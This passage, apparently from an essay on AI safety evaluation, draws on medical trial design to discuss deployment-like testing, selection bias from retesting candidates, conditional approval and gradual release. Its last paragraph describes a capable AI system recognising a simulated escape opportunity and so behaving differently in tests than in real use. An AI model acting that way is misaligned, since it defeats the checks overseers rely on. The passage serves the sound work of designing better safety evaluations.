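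A better test would take the kind of action people plan to take and measure its effect on the target directly. The heart trial did this by giving patients the actual drugs, counting deaths, and including a placebo group to show how many would have died anyway. It needed many hundreds of patients. An equivalent test for an AI system would give it the tools, freedom and level of capability it will have after release, in a setting where a failure does limited damage. People would then judge the results by a standard that played no part in its training.

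Developers also have to keep the test out of the selection process. Suppose that only 1 in 100 candidate systems is sound, that sound systems always pass the test, and that unsound ones pass 5 per cent of the time. A developer who keeps producing candidates until one passes will get a sound system only about 17 per cent of the time. Arbital describes a related risk that somebody will eventually lower the standard if no available system meets it. Developers can reduce the selection problem by reserving some tests and using them once, on the final candidate.

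Medical researchers also keep collecting evidence after a treatment is approved. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of conditional approvals, in which regulators accept a treatment based on a surrogate and reassess it once trials have measured the final outcome. A gradual release of an AI system could work similarly if the harm appears early enough to measure and the developers can still withdraw the system.

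Tests cannot always reproduce the conditions a system will face in use. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this problem to King Lear's, who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still had a kingdom to give away. Developers can simulate a situation in which an AI system could escape their control, but a capable system may recognise the simulation, and nobody can safely test it in the real situation. Evidence about how it would behave there would have to come from its internal workings, or from an understanding of how its training shaped its goals.
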